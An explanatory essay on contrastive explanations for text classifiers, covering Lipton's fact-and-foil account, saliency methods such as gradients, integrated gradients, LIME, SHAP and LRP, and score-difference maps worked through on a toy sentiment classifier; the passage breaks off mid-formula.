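# Explaining why a text classifier chose one label rather than another

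## The two questions and the parts of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Companies use classifiers to sort email and to find complaints among customer comments. Researchers often test them on film reviews, where the list is short (positive, negative, sometimes neutral) and anyone can check the result. Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "The film is gorgeous but slow" positive. Someone might ask "Why positive?" to find out what led the classifier to that label, or "Why positive and not negative?" to find out what put positive ahead of negative. In conversation, people switch between the two questions without noticing. Most of the tools that researchers have built for explaining classifiers highlight words in the text, usually without any explanation of which question the highlighting answers.

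### Fact and foil

Research on classifiers has borrowed its account of such questions from Peter Lipton, a philosopher at Cambridge. In *Contrastive Explanation* and related papers, he starts from the view that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Every event has a long causal history, so this leaves far too many possible explanations. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton gives the example of a student who blames a late essay on the Big Bang, which is a cause of the lateness but does not explain it. Many why-questions narrow the choice because they have the form "Why P rather than Q?". P is the **fact**, or what happened. Q is the **foil**, an alternative that did not happen and that the questioner compares with the fact. A good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the causal history of the foil.

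In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates this with a race that Johnson won after taking steroids. If Christie had taken none, the steroids explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but they do not explain why Johnson beat another runner who had also taken them. The steroids contributed equally to Johnson's win in both cases, and only the foil has changed.

The foil matters even when the outcomes exclude each other, as they do in a race, which (normally) has one winner, or in a classifier that gives one label. Lipton rejects what he calls the exclusion model, on which anyone who knows why Johnson won also knows why everyone else lost. If that model were right, whatever explained Johnson's win over one rival would explain his win over all of them, and the steroids plainly don't. The same objection applies to classifiers. A person who takes a list of the words behind "positive" as the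 answer to "Why not negative?" is relying on the exclusion model, probably without knowing it.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different test: an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash passes his test because it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton objects that the test is too easy to pass. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the Monash invitation would still pass but would no longer explain his choice, so an explanation must also take into account whether Oxford had invited him.

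Lipton admits that his version works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two runners. Mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature went up, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. A single review with one label seems closer to the thermometer case. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) puts Lipton's idea into formal logic for use with classifiers and defines the two situations separately. Given two people with similar backgrounds and different credit ratings, its method looks for the conditions that separate them. Given a single case, it looks for the reasons that secure the actual label and a hypothetical set of reasons that would have secured the other label, with as much overlap between the two sets as possible.

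A neural network offers another way around the difficulty because it computes a score for every label, including those it does not choose. One can trace how it computed each score, and so compare how the chosen and rejected labels got theirs.

People seldom say which foil they have in mind. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He concluded that people who ask why P happened are asking why P happened rather than some Q, even when they don't state Q, and named this as one of the main findings that AI researchers had overlooked. For example, someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may have expected her to leave it shut or to open the window, or may have expected Michael to open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected the door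 to stay shut, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

People do not always explain contrastively, so Miller's claim that all why-questions are contrastive is too strong. He also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, holding that some questions are about a plain fact. A curious person may want the unbroken causal story of how something came about, without comparing it to an alternative, whereas a surprised person tends to ask a contrastive question. Both kinds of question arise with classifiers. A customer who expected a different decision already has a foil in mind, while a developer who wants to know what a model has learned from its training data may not.

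In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg tested how listeners work out the foil when nobody states it. They gave 200 people fifteen short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose the contrast they thought a questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged the same alternatives by what could happen next, by what was closest to the actual event, or by what could have happened instead. The chosen foils correlated most strongly with the judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next). Four language models given the same task showed no consistent pattern, though three of them were small or old by 2026. Besch and Gerstenberg advise that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may have to spell out the foil. A word-highlighting tool has even less information about the foil, because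 it usually receives a text and a label but no question.

Naming a foil also leaves the explainer with less to explain. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To answer "Why a beetle instead of a spider?", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Six legs do not make an animal a beetle, so a full answer to "Why a beetle?" would also have to mention wings, eyes and stingers. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives a similar example from hiring. Person X got the job partly because they applied for it, but no sensible explainer would mention the application. The omission makes sense if the comparison is with a rejected candidate, who also applied.

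Miller reports Lipton's argument that reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" does not remove the need to choose a foil, because answering the second question still means giving all the causes of P. With a classifier, the problem depends on the number of labels. If the only labels are positive and negative, "not positive" means "negative", so there is one possible foil. If there is also a neutral label, "not positive" covers two outcomes, which may need different answers.

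A contrastive explanation is an explanation of why the classifier gave the fact rather than a named foil, which here is always a label. (Contrastive learning, a method of training models, is unrelated.) Miller warns against confusing foils with the counterfactuals used in theories of causation, where one imagines that a cause is absent and considers whether the effect would still occur. Deleting "gorgeous" from the review is a counterfactual in this sense because it changes a possible cause, whereas the foil "negative" is an alternative outcome.

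### From a sentence to a label

Most current text classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is typically several hundred long or more. It then revises these vectors in a series of layers, each of which updates a token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "slow" may therefore reflect the words "gorgeous but" before it.

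The decision concerns the whole text, so the classifier needs one vector for all of it. Some classifiers average the token vectors. Others take the final vector of a special marker that the software adds to the text. Either way the result is the pooled vector, here written $h$. For each label $k$ the classifier holds a vector of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, both learned in training, and in the simplest design it computes

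$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k .$$

The number $z_k$ is the **label score**, which the technical literature calls a logit. It can be any number, above or below zero, and means little on its own. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one. All the labels share that sum, so a label's probability can fall when another label's score rises, even if its own score stays the same. The classifier then chooses the label with the highest probability, which also has the highest score.

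A real transformer has far too many numbers for anyone to check an explanation by hand. An invented classifier is more useful for that purpose. It has three labels, and each word adds a fixed amount to each label's score, whatever the other words are. For "The film is gorgeous but slow" the contributions are these:

| Word | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
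| film | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| is | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gorgeous | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| slow | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| **Label score** | **2.7** | **2.1** | **0.0** |
| **Probability** | **0.62** | **0.34** | **0.04** |

Each score is the sum of its column. The exponentials of the three scores are about 14.88, 8.17 and 1, which add up to 24.05, and dividing 14.88 by 24.05 gives the 0.62 for "positive". The fact is therefore "positive", and either of the other labels can serve as the foil. This toy model is simpler than a transformer, where the effect of "slow" depends on the words around it, so readers can easily see what each word contributed.

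### What it takes for an explanation to be right

People usually explain a classifier's decision with a saliency map, which gives each word a number indicating how much it contributed to a chosen output of the model. When that output is the fact's score, without comparison to a foil, the map is a single-label explanation. The toy classifier's positive column is such a map, with 2.0 for "gorgeous", 1.0 for "film", and −0.5 for "slow".

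This map shows exactly how the positive score arose, so it does well on **faithfulness**, which is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on. It does less well on **plausibility**, which is how well an explanation matches the words people would pick. A person asked to mark the words that make the review positive would surely mark "gorgeous" and not "film". A researcher who checks saliency maps only against human highlighting would therefore rate this one lower, even though it is accurate.

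Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how much the two can differ. They examine two-part systems in which a selector picks out some words of the text and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was short. A selector could decide on a label from the word "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", having learned that the predictor would choose the same label from that word. The highlight would look sensible to a reader even though it omits the word that determined the label.

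Jacovi and Goldberg also tested for a related kind of hidden signal. They trained a separate classifier to guess the system's decision from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. One of their datasets was SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, with the neutral ones left out. The classifier scored 59.7, 62.8 and 52.2 on SST-2 for three different systems, where chance was 50. On a collection of news articles with four topics, it scored between 35 and 42, where chance was 25. The SST-2 margins are modest, and the third is close to zero. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing in the design prevented the predictors from using the positions, not that the predictors did so.

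One of the hidden routes they list is that a system can settle on a label by default, after finding no sign of the others. A two-label classifier might call a review positive because the review contains no complaint. The answer to the contrastive question "Why positive and not negative?" would then be that something was missing, but a saliency map scores only the words that are present.

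## Why ordinary saliency maps do not say which label they compare against

A transformer has no table of word contributions like the toy classifier's, so researchers have to estimate them. Their methods differ in how they estimate a word's contribution and in which classifier output they measure it for. Users tend to overlook the choice of output, although it determines which why-question a saliency map can help answer.

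### What each method explains

The cheapest source of word scores is attention, the step in each layer that passes information between tokens. A layer gives token $i$ a weight for every token $j$ in the text:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot g_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot g_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $g_j$ are vectors that the layer computes from the two tokens, and $d$ is their length. The weights are positive and add up to one, so people often colour the words of a review by them. But the formula contains no label, and the classifier computes the weights before it reaches the label vectors $w_k$. Swapping the vectors and constants of "positive" and "negative" would exchange the two labels' scores but leave the attention map unchanged. So raw attention can't explain "Why positive?", let alone "Why positive and not negative?". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of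 highlighting methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attention as at best a partial attribution, since it captures which tokens the model attends to but not why they matter for the prediction.

Gradient methods do involve a label. Each token enters the first layer as a vector called an embedding, here $e_i$, and the gradient of a label score $z_t$ with respect to $e_i$ measures how fast the score changes as the numbers in that vector change. This gives hundreds of numbers per token, which someone has to reduce to one. In a university lecture, Marasović, in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, lists three ways to do so (a sum, a norm, or a dot product with the embedding itself) and three outputs whose gradient one could take (the top label's probability, its logit, or the training loss). Two common combinations are the gradient norm and gradient times input:

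$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial e_i}$$

A norm is a length, so it is never negative. A word that pushes the score up and a word that pushes it down can get the same high value, and the reader can't tell which is which. Gradient times input keeps the sign.

Both formulas look only at tiny changes around the actual text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit for the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

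$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, $x_i$ is one number in one embedding, and the software adds up the attributions for each token. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral well enough. They define $f$ as a function with values between 0 and 1, which suits a label's probability but not its score.

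LIME and SHAP need no gradients, because they remove words and run the classifier again. For LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, the software makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, records the classifier's output on each copy, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

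$z$ is a shortened copy of the text, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words are left in it, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ limits the number of words in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the saliency map. The output $f$ is the probability of one label, and Ribeiro and colleagues say in a footnote that they explain each label separately when there are several. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, object that this leaves users to relate the separate explanations, even though the same features may matter for more than one label.

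SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present. In other words, one adds the words one at a time, notes how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives, and averages over every possible order. The definition of $v$ has to settle what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey list three answers: fill the gap with a fixed reference, average over many references, or average over what the remaining words make likely. All three start from the same $f$, which for classifiers with several labels they take to be the score of one target label.

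Suppose the toy classifier's input records each word as present (1) or absent (0). Applied to the positive score, with the empty text as the reference, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP all return the positive column of the table. LIME does too if it is fitted to the score instead of the probability, with no limit on the number of words. The gradient norm returns the same column without the minus signs. On a real transformer the methods often disagree, but switching between them does not introduce a second label to compare against.

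### Adding the same amount to every score

A single-label map of a raw score has a deeper problem than the missing foil, because the classifier's behaviour does not determine the map. The proof takes a few lines. Start with any classifier, with scores $z_k(x)$, and any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the text but not on the label. Build a shifted classifier by adding that quantity to every score:

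$$\tilde z_k(x) = z_k(x) + c(x)$$

Its probabilities are

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k .$$

The two classifiers give every text the same label with the same probabilities, so nobody who sees only those outputs could tell them apart. The difference between any two scores is also unchanged, since

$$\tilde z_a - \tilde z_b = (z_a + c) - (z_b + c) = z_a - z_b .$$

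The gradient of a single score, however, becomes $\nabla z_t + \nabla c$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP are all linear, so the map of a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. The shifted classifier's map for "positive" is the old map plus the map of $c$, which can be almost any function of the input.

In the toy classifier, let $c$ be 3 whenever the text contains the word "The". This changes the example review's scores from 2.7, 2.1 and 0.0 to 5.7, 5.1 and 3.0. The probabilities are still 0.62, 0.34 and 0.04, but the most important word in the positive map is now "The", with 3.0 against 2.0 for "gorgeous". If we instead subtract the positive score from all three scores, the positive score becomes zero for every text and its saliency map is blank, but the classifier still calls this review positive with probability 0.62.

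Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument for gradients and concluded that individual scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated it on an image classifier. They added the same quantity to all its scores, which moved the score-based heatmaps into a corner of the picture but did not change the output probabilities or the heatmaps based on them.

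The argument also limits a guarantee that people often cite in favour of integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the other methods that have it. If the output is taken to be the probabilities, the original and shifted classifiers are the same function and the guarantee applies. If it is taken to be the scores, they are different functions and may get different maps. The guarantee therefore still holds when integrated gradients is run on a raw score, but it loses most of its value.

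People rarely tamper with real classifiers in this way, and the proof shows only that an ordinary classifier's probabilities would look the same if its scores had a large common part, not that they have one. But training does little to control the common part. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that, in image classifiers, softmax cancels any shift common to all scores, so training does not push such shifts to follow the content of the input in any systematic way.

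Training does not add a common part to the last layer either. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct label and $p_k$ for every other label. These derivatives add up to zero, so a plain gradient step leaves the sum of the label vectors $w_k$ unchanged. If the starting weights were small, a two-label classifier may end up with scores that are close to negatives of each other. A map of the positive label's score would then be roughly half the map of the difference, and leaving out the foil would do little harm. This is an argument about the last layer, not a measurement, and with three or more labels no score has to be the negative of another.

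Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that score gradients look so sensible in ordinary image classifiers, since nothing in the probabilities forces them to. They hypothesize that a label's score also reflects how typical the input is of that label's training examples. When they trained image classifiers to capture this typicality better or worse, the maps became more or less structured accordingly. If the same holds for text, the 1.0 that "film" adds to the positive score plausibly means that the word is typical of positive reviews and just as typical of negative ones. The map of a raw score can therefore be informative without showing why one label beat the other.

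### Scores, probabilities and single outputs

A probability is a different kind of target, because softmax has already compared the labels. Writing out its gradient, from the derivative of softmax that Lerma and Lucas give, makes the comparison visible:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,\big(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j\big)$$

Every term contains a difference between two scores, so a $c(x)$ added to every score cancels. The foil is a mixture of all the other labels, weighted by their probabilities. In the toy example, "negative" has 89 per cent of the probability not assigned to "positive" and "neutral" has 11 per cent, so a map of the positive probability mostly compares "positive" with "negative". The user did not choose this mixture, and it would be different for another review.

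Some two-label classifiers have a third kind of target. They compute one number $z$ instead of two scores, and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad p_{\text{neg}} = 1 - p_{\text{pos}}$$

With two softmax scores, dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_{\text{pos}}}$ gives

$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})}} ,$$

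so the single number $z$ corresponds to the score difference. It is already a contrast, and the argument from the added quantity does not apply to it, because adding anything to $z$ changes the probabilities. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, prove that the two designs are equivalent under training by gradient descent. Two sentiment classifiers can therefore behave alike and still get different kinds of explanation from the same software. For the one with a single output, a map of "the logit" compares positive with negative. For the one with two outputs, it compares positive with nothing.

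The table shows gradient times input for each target, calculated from the toy classifier's contributions. The single output excludes the neutral label, and its values are the contributions to positive minus those to negative.

| Target | film | gorgeous | slow | Foil |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Score for positive | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.50 | none |
| Probability of positive | 0.02 | 0.69 | −0.44 | negative and neutral, weighted |
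| Single two-label output | 0.00 | 3.00 | −2.00 | negative |

"Film" is half as important as "gorgeous" for the score and almost irrelevant for the probability. "Slow" counts slightly against the label for the score but strongly against it for the probability.

When the classifier is nearly certain, a gradient map of the probability fades because all the $p_j$ in the gradient formula are close to zero. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods that suffer from this fading. They also tried the logarithm of the probability on image classifiers and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference. This is unsurprising for plain gradients, since taking the logarithm only divides the whole map by $p_t$, which doesn't change the order of the inputs.

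Experiments have not settled which target is best. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods based on class activation maps, which are common for images, did better with probabilities, integration-based methods did better with scores, and plain gradient methods did better sometimes with one and sometimes with the other. Such a ranking can mislead, because a method may rank high by locating the object in a picture without separating one label from another. In Wang and Wang's image experiments, explanations of scores were better at locating objects, while explanations of probabilities brought out the contrast between classes.

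With only two labels, probabilities have a further peculiarity. They add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount:

$$p_{\text{pos}} + p_{\text{neg}} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla p_{\text{neg}} = -\nabla p_{\text{pos}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert\nabla p_{\text{neg}}\rVert = \lVert\nabla p_{\text{pos}}\rVert$$

With two labels, a gradient-norm map for "Why positive?" is thus identical to one for "Why negative?". The match follows from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the classifier "looked at the same words" for both labels. Using the training loss as the output does not help, because the loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its probability, and its gradient is the same vector up to a scale factor. A signed method gives two maps that differ only in sign. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a LIME example in which a classifier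 sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. Removing the word "Posting" lowers the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43 and raises that of Christianity by the same 0.15. One signed map therefore covers both labels and contains all the information LIME gives about the contrast. With three labels, the gradients still add up to zero, but no two of them need be opposites.

LIME can also be fitted to scores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes this as more natural in one way, because a linear model and a score can both take any value. But it adds that the coefficients then describe changes in a number further removed from the final decision. For a contrastive question, the choice of whether to fit scores also determines whether the other labels enter the calculation.

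Whether a saliency map explains a score or a probability often depends on the software. Wang and Wang reported in 2022 that classifiers written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually leave out the final softmax and return scores. Explanation tools such as Captum and TorchRay then explain scores, even when they run a method like integrated gradients that its inventors defined for probabilities. This convention has also lasted in research. For example, one of Sarpong and Commey's model reports, from 2026, applies integrated gradients to the score of the predicted class. Users can check their setup by looking at the numbers that the explained function returns for all the labels of a text. If the numbers are never negative and always add up to one, the map explains a probability. Otherwise, it probably explains a score.

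### The foil and the reference input

Some of the confusion about foils comes from the fact that several of these methods already involve a comparison. Integrated gradients compare the text with a reference input $x'$, and their values add up to the change in output between the two:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the reference by the way people assign blame: when we call something a cause, we imagine what would have happened without it. Sarpong and Commey sum up the role of the reference in the question "Compared to what?", where "what" means another text rather than a foil. The choice of $x'$ determines which text the map compares the review with, but whether the map also compares the label with another label, and which one, depends on $f$.

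The two choices are independent. The next table applies integrated gradients to the toy review with two references and two outputs. ("The" and "is" get zero throughout.)

| Reference text | Output $f$ | film | gorgeous | but | slow | Sum |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| no words | positive score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| "The film is" | positive score | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
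| no words | positive minus neutral | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 2.7 |
| "The film is" | positive minus neutral | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.9 |

Adding "film" to the reference text reduces the word's value to zero, because it no longer distinguishes the review from the reference. This change does not affect the values of "gorgeous" and "slow", but adding the foil "neutral" does. The first and third rows have the same sum, because the neutral score happens to be zero for both the review and the empty text, but they divide it differently among the words.

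A reference can't replace a foil, even when it is a text with the other label. Suppose someone explains a review's positive score using a harsh review as the reference $x'$. The map then shows which differences between the two reviews account for the explained review's higher positive score. The calculation doesn't use the negative score, so a word that raised both scores equally would still count as a reason for "positive".

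For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference of all-zero embeddings, which corresponds to no actual sentence. They also advise checking that the output at the reference is close to zero, so that the values can be read as dividing up $f(x)$ itself. With two labels and a probability as the output, this conflicts with their advice that the reference carry no signal. If the probability of "positive" is near zero at the reference, the probability of "negative" is near one, so the classifier confidently calls the supposedly empty text negative. If the classifier has no preference at the reference, each label gets 0.5, and the values add up to $p_{\text{pos}}(x) - 0.5$.

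Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a checklist of ten things that a study should report about its saliency maps. One item covers the output that the map explains, such as a class score, a probability or a loss, and another covers the reference input. No item mentions a foil. A study that explained a score difference could report it as the output, but a study could also report "score for positive, all-zero reference" and satisfy both items without comparing "positive" with any other label.

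## Explaining the difference between two label scores

Putting a foil into a saliency map does not take a new method. It is enough to change the output that an existing method explains. With $a$ for the fact and $b$ for the foil, the new output is the **score difference**

$$d_{ab}(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x) = \log\frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)} .$$

The second equality holds because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. In the toy review, the positive score is higher than the negative one by 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6. The exponential of 0.6 is about 1.82, which matches the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.62/0.34.

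Anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels in the subtraction, so the shifted classifiers of the previous section get the same map as the originals. The scores of all other labels drop out too. If the last layer has the simple form given earlier, the difference is

$$d_{ab} = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b),$$

and software can treat the two labels as a single output with its own weight vector. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, do this with large language models. They take a place where the model wrote a wrong token, subtract the score of a correct token, and trace the difference back to the prompt. Their reason for subtracting is that it removes computation that the two tokens share and that has nothing to do with the mistake.

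### Four contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, wrote out the contrastive versions of three common methods. Two of them start from the gradient of the score difference with respect to a token's embedding:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial (z_a - z_b)}{\partial e_i}, \qquad S_i^{\text{norm}} = \lVert g_i \rVert_1, \qquad S_i^{\text{input}} = g_i \cdot e_i .$$

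The subscript 1 means that the norm adds up the absolute values of the numbers in the vector. The other method, erasure, sets one token's embedding to zero and runs the classifier again. If $x_{\neg i}$ is the text without token $i$, the score is

$$S_i^{\text{erase}} = \big[z_a(x) - z_a(x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[z_b(x) - z_b(x_{\neg i})\big] = d_{ab}(x) - d_{ab}(x_{\neg i}).$$

A token scores highly if erasing it lowers the fact's score, raises the foil's, or both. Erasure measures this change directly but requires one extra run per token. The gradient only approximates the change.

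Like the ordinary gradient norm, the contrastive gradient norm is never negative, so it cannot show which words favoured the fact and which favoured the foil. This was one of Yin and Neubig's reasons for leaving the norm out of their user study.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, applied both gradient formulas to text classifiers and added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP begins with an output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ hands its share, $R_j$, down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

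$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of a unit in the lower layer and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, it passes them relevances of 2 and 1. Each unit passes on all of its relevance, so the words' relevances add up to the label score $z_a$. The contrastive version starts from $z_a - z_b$ instead of $z_a$.

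Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) report in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that LRP's original rules give the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor and ignoring adjustments for numerical stability. Newer versions depart from those rules. Eberle and colleagues handle attention and normalisation layers separately because plain gradients are less faithful in transformers, and Tan and colleagues use a variant that no longer preserves the total exactly.

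Each of the four methods keeps its limitations when applied to the difference between two scores. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output stops rising once two inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, erasing either one changes nothing, and the gradient is also zero. Suppose a review says both "gorgeous" and "stunning", and either word alone would push the positive score as high and the negative score as low as they will go. Erasing one word then leaves both scores unchanged, so erasure gives each word zero for the difference, just as it would for a single score.

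### The toy review against two foils

In the toy classifier, gradient times input, erasure and LRP all give the same contrastive map. Each word's value in the map is its contribution to the fact's score minus its contribution to the foil's.

| Word | Positive rather than negative | Positive rather than neutral |
|---|---:|---:|
| film | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| gorgeous | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| but | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| slow | −2.0 | −0.8 |
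| **Score difference** | **0.6** | **2.7** |

"Film" was the second most important word in the single-label map, but it has no effect on the contrast between "positive" and "negative" because it adds 1.0 to both scores. It does affect the contrast with "neutral", because it is a better sign of an opinionated review than of a neutral one. "But" adds a little to the positive score, more to the negative score and nothing to the neutral one, so it counts against "positive" when the foil is "negative" and for it when the foil is "neutral".

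"Gorgeous" is the top word in both columns, but removing it would reverse only the comparison with "negative". Without it, the scores would be 0.7 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and 0.5 for "neutral", so the classifier would call the review negative. Someone who asks "Why positive and not negative?" can learn from the first column that the result depended on this one word, while "slow" favored "negative". The single-label map, with 2.0 for "gorgeous" and −0.5 for "slow", makes the result look much more secure than it was.

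The columns add up to the score differences because the toy classifier gives every label a score of zero when the text is empty. A real classifier may score one label higher than another even on an empty text. Integrated gradients would then divide up only $d_{ab}(x) - d_{ab}(x')$, the change in the lead between the reference input and the text. The remainder, $d_{ab}(x')$, is a default preference that belongs to no word, so a full explanation has to include it as well.

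### Subtracting two finished maps

A user who already has one map for "positive" and another for "negative" may be tempted to subtract them word by word. For a linear method this is exactly right, since the map of a difference is the difference of the maps:

$$S_i(z_a - z_b) = S_i(z_a) - S_i(z_b).$$

Gradient times input and erasure have this property. Integrated gradients also has it if both maps use the same reference input, and SHAP has it if both maps treat absent words the same way. With LIME, the subtraction works only if both maps come from the same shortened copies of the text and neither map is limited to a set number of words. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) rely on the same property in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Their method tracks how much each token adds to a word's score in every layer of a language model, and they define its contrastive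 version as a subtraction.

LRP needs more care, because merging the two labels into one output with weights $w_a - w_b$ can give a different map from subtracting the two separate maps. One run can still give the difference of the separate maps if it starts with $z_a$ at the fact and $-z_b$ at the foil. This works because the proportions in which LRP divides relevance depend on the activations and the weights but not on the amount being divided. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) describes a widely used rule that passes relevance only along positive weights. Suppose two inputs add 3 and 1 to the fact's score, and 1 and 2 to the foil's. Subtracting the separate maps gives 2 and −1. The merged output has the weights 2 and −1, so the rule sends all the relevance to the first input and the map is 1 and 0. Both maps add up to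 the score difference of 1, but the merged map doesn't show that the second input favoured the foil.

Many maps are also processed before anyone sees them, and most processing breaks the equality. The next table compares the correct contrast between "positive" and "negative" with the result of processing the two maps first.

| Procedure | film | gorgeous | but | slow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explain the score difference | 0.00 | 3.00 | −0.40 | −2.00 |
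| Take absolute values, then subtract | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Set negative values to zero, then subtract | 0.00 | 2.00 | −0.40 | −1.50 |
| Scale both maps to the same total, then subtract | −0.29 | 3.29 | −0.57 | −2.43 |

Absolute values do the most damage to "gorgeous", which raises one score by 2.0 and lowers the other by 1.0. These effects should add up to 3.0, but without their signs they partly cancel. Gradient norms have the same problem in a worse form, because a norm discards the direction of a whole vector. By the triangle inequality,

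$$\big|\,\lVert \nabla z_a\rVert - \lVert \nabla z_b\rVert\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert \nabla z_a - \nabla z_b\rVert ,$$

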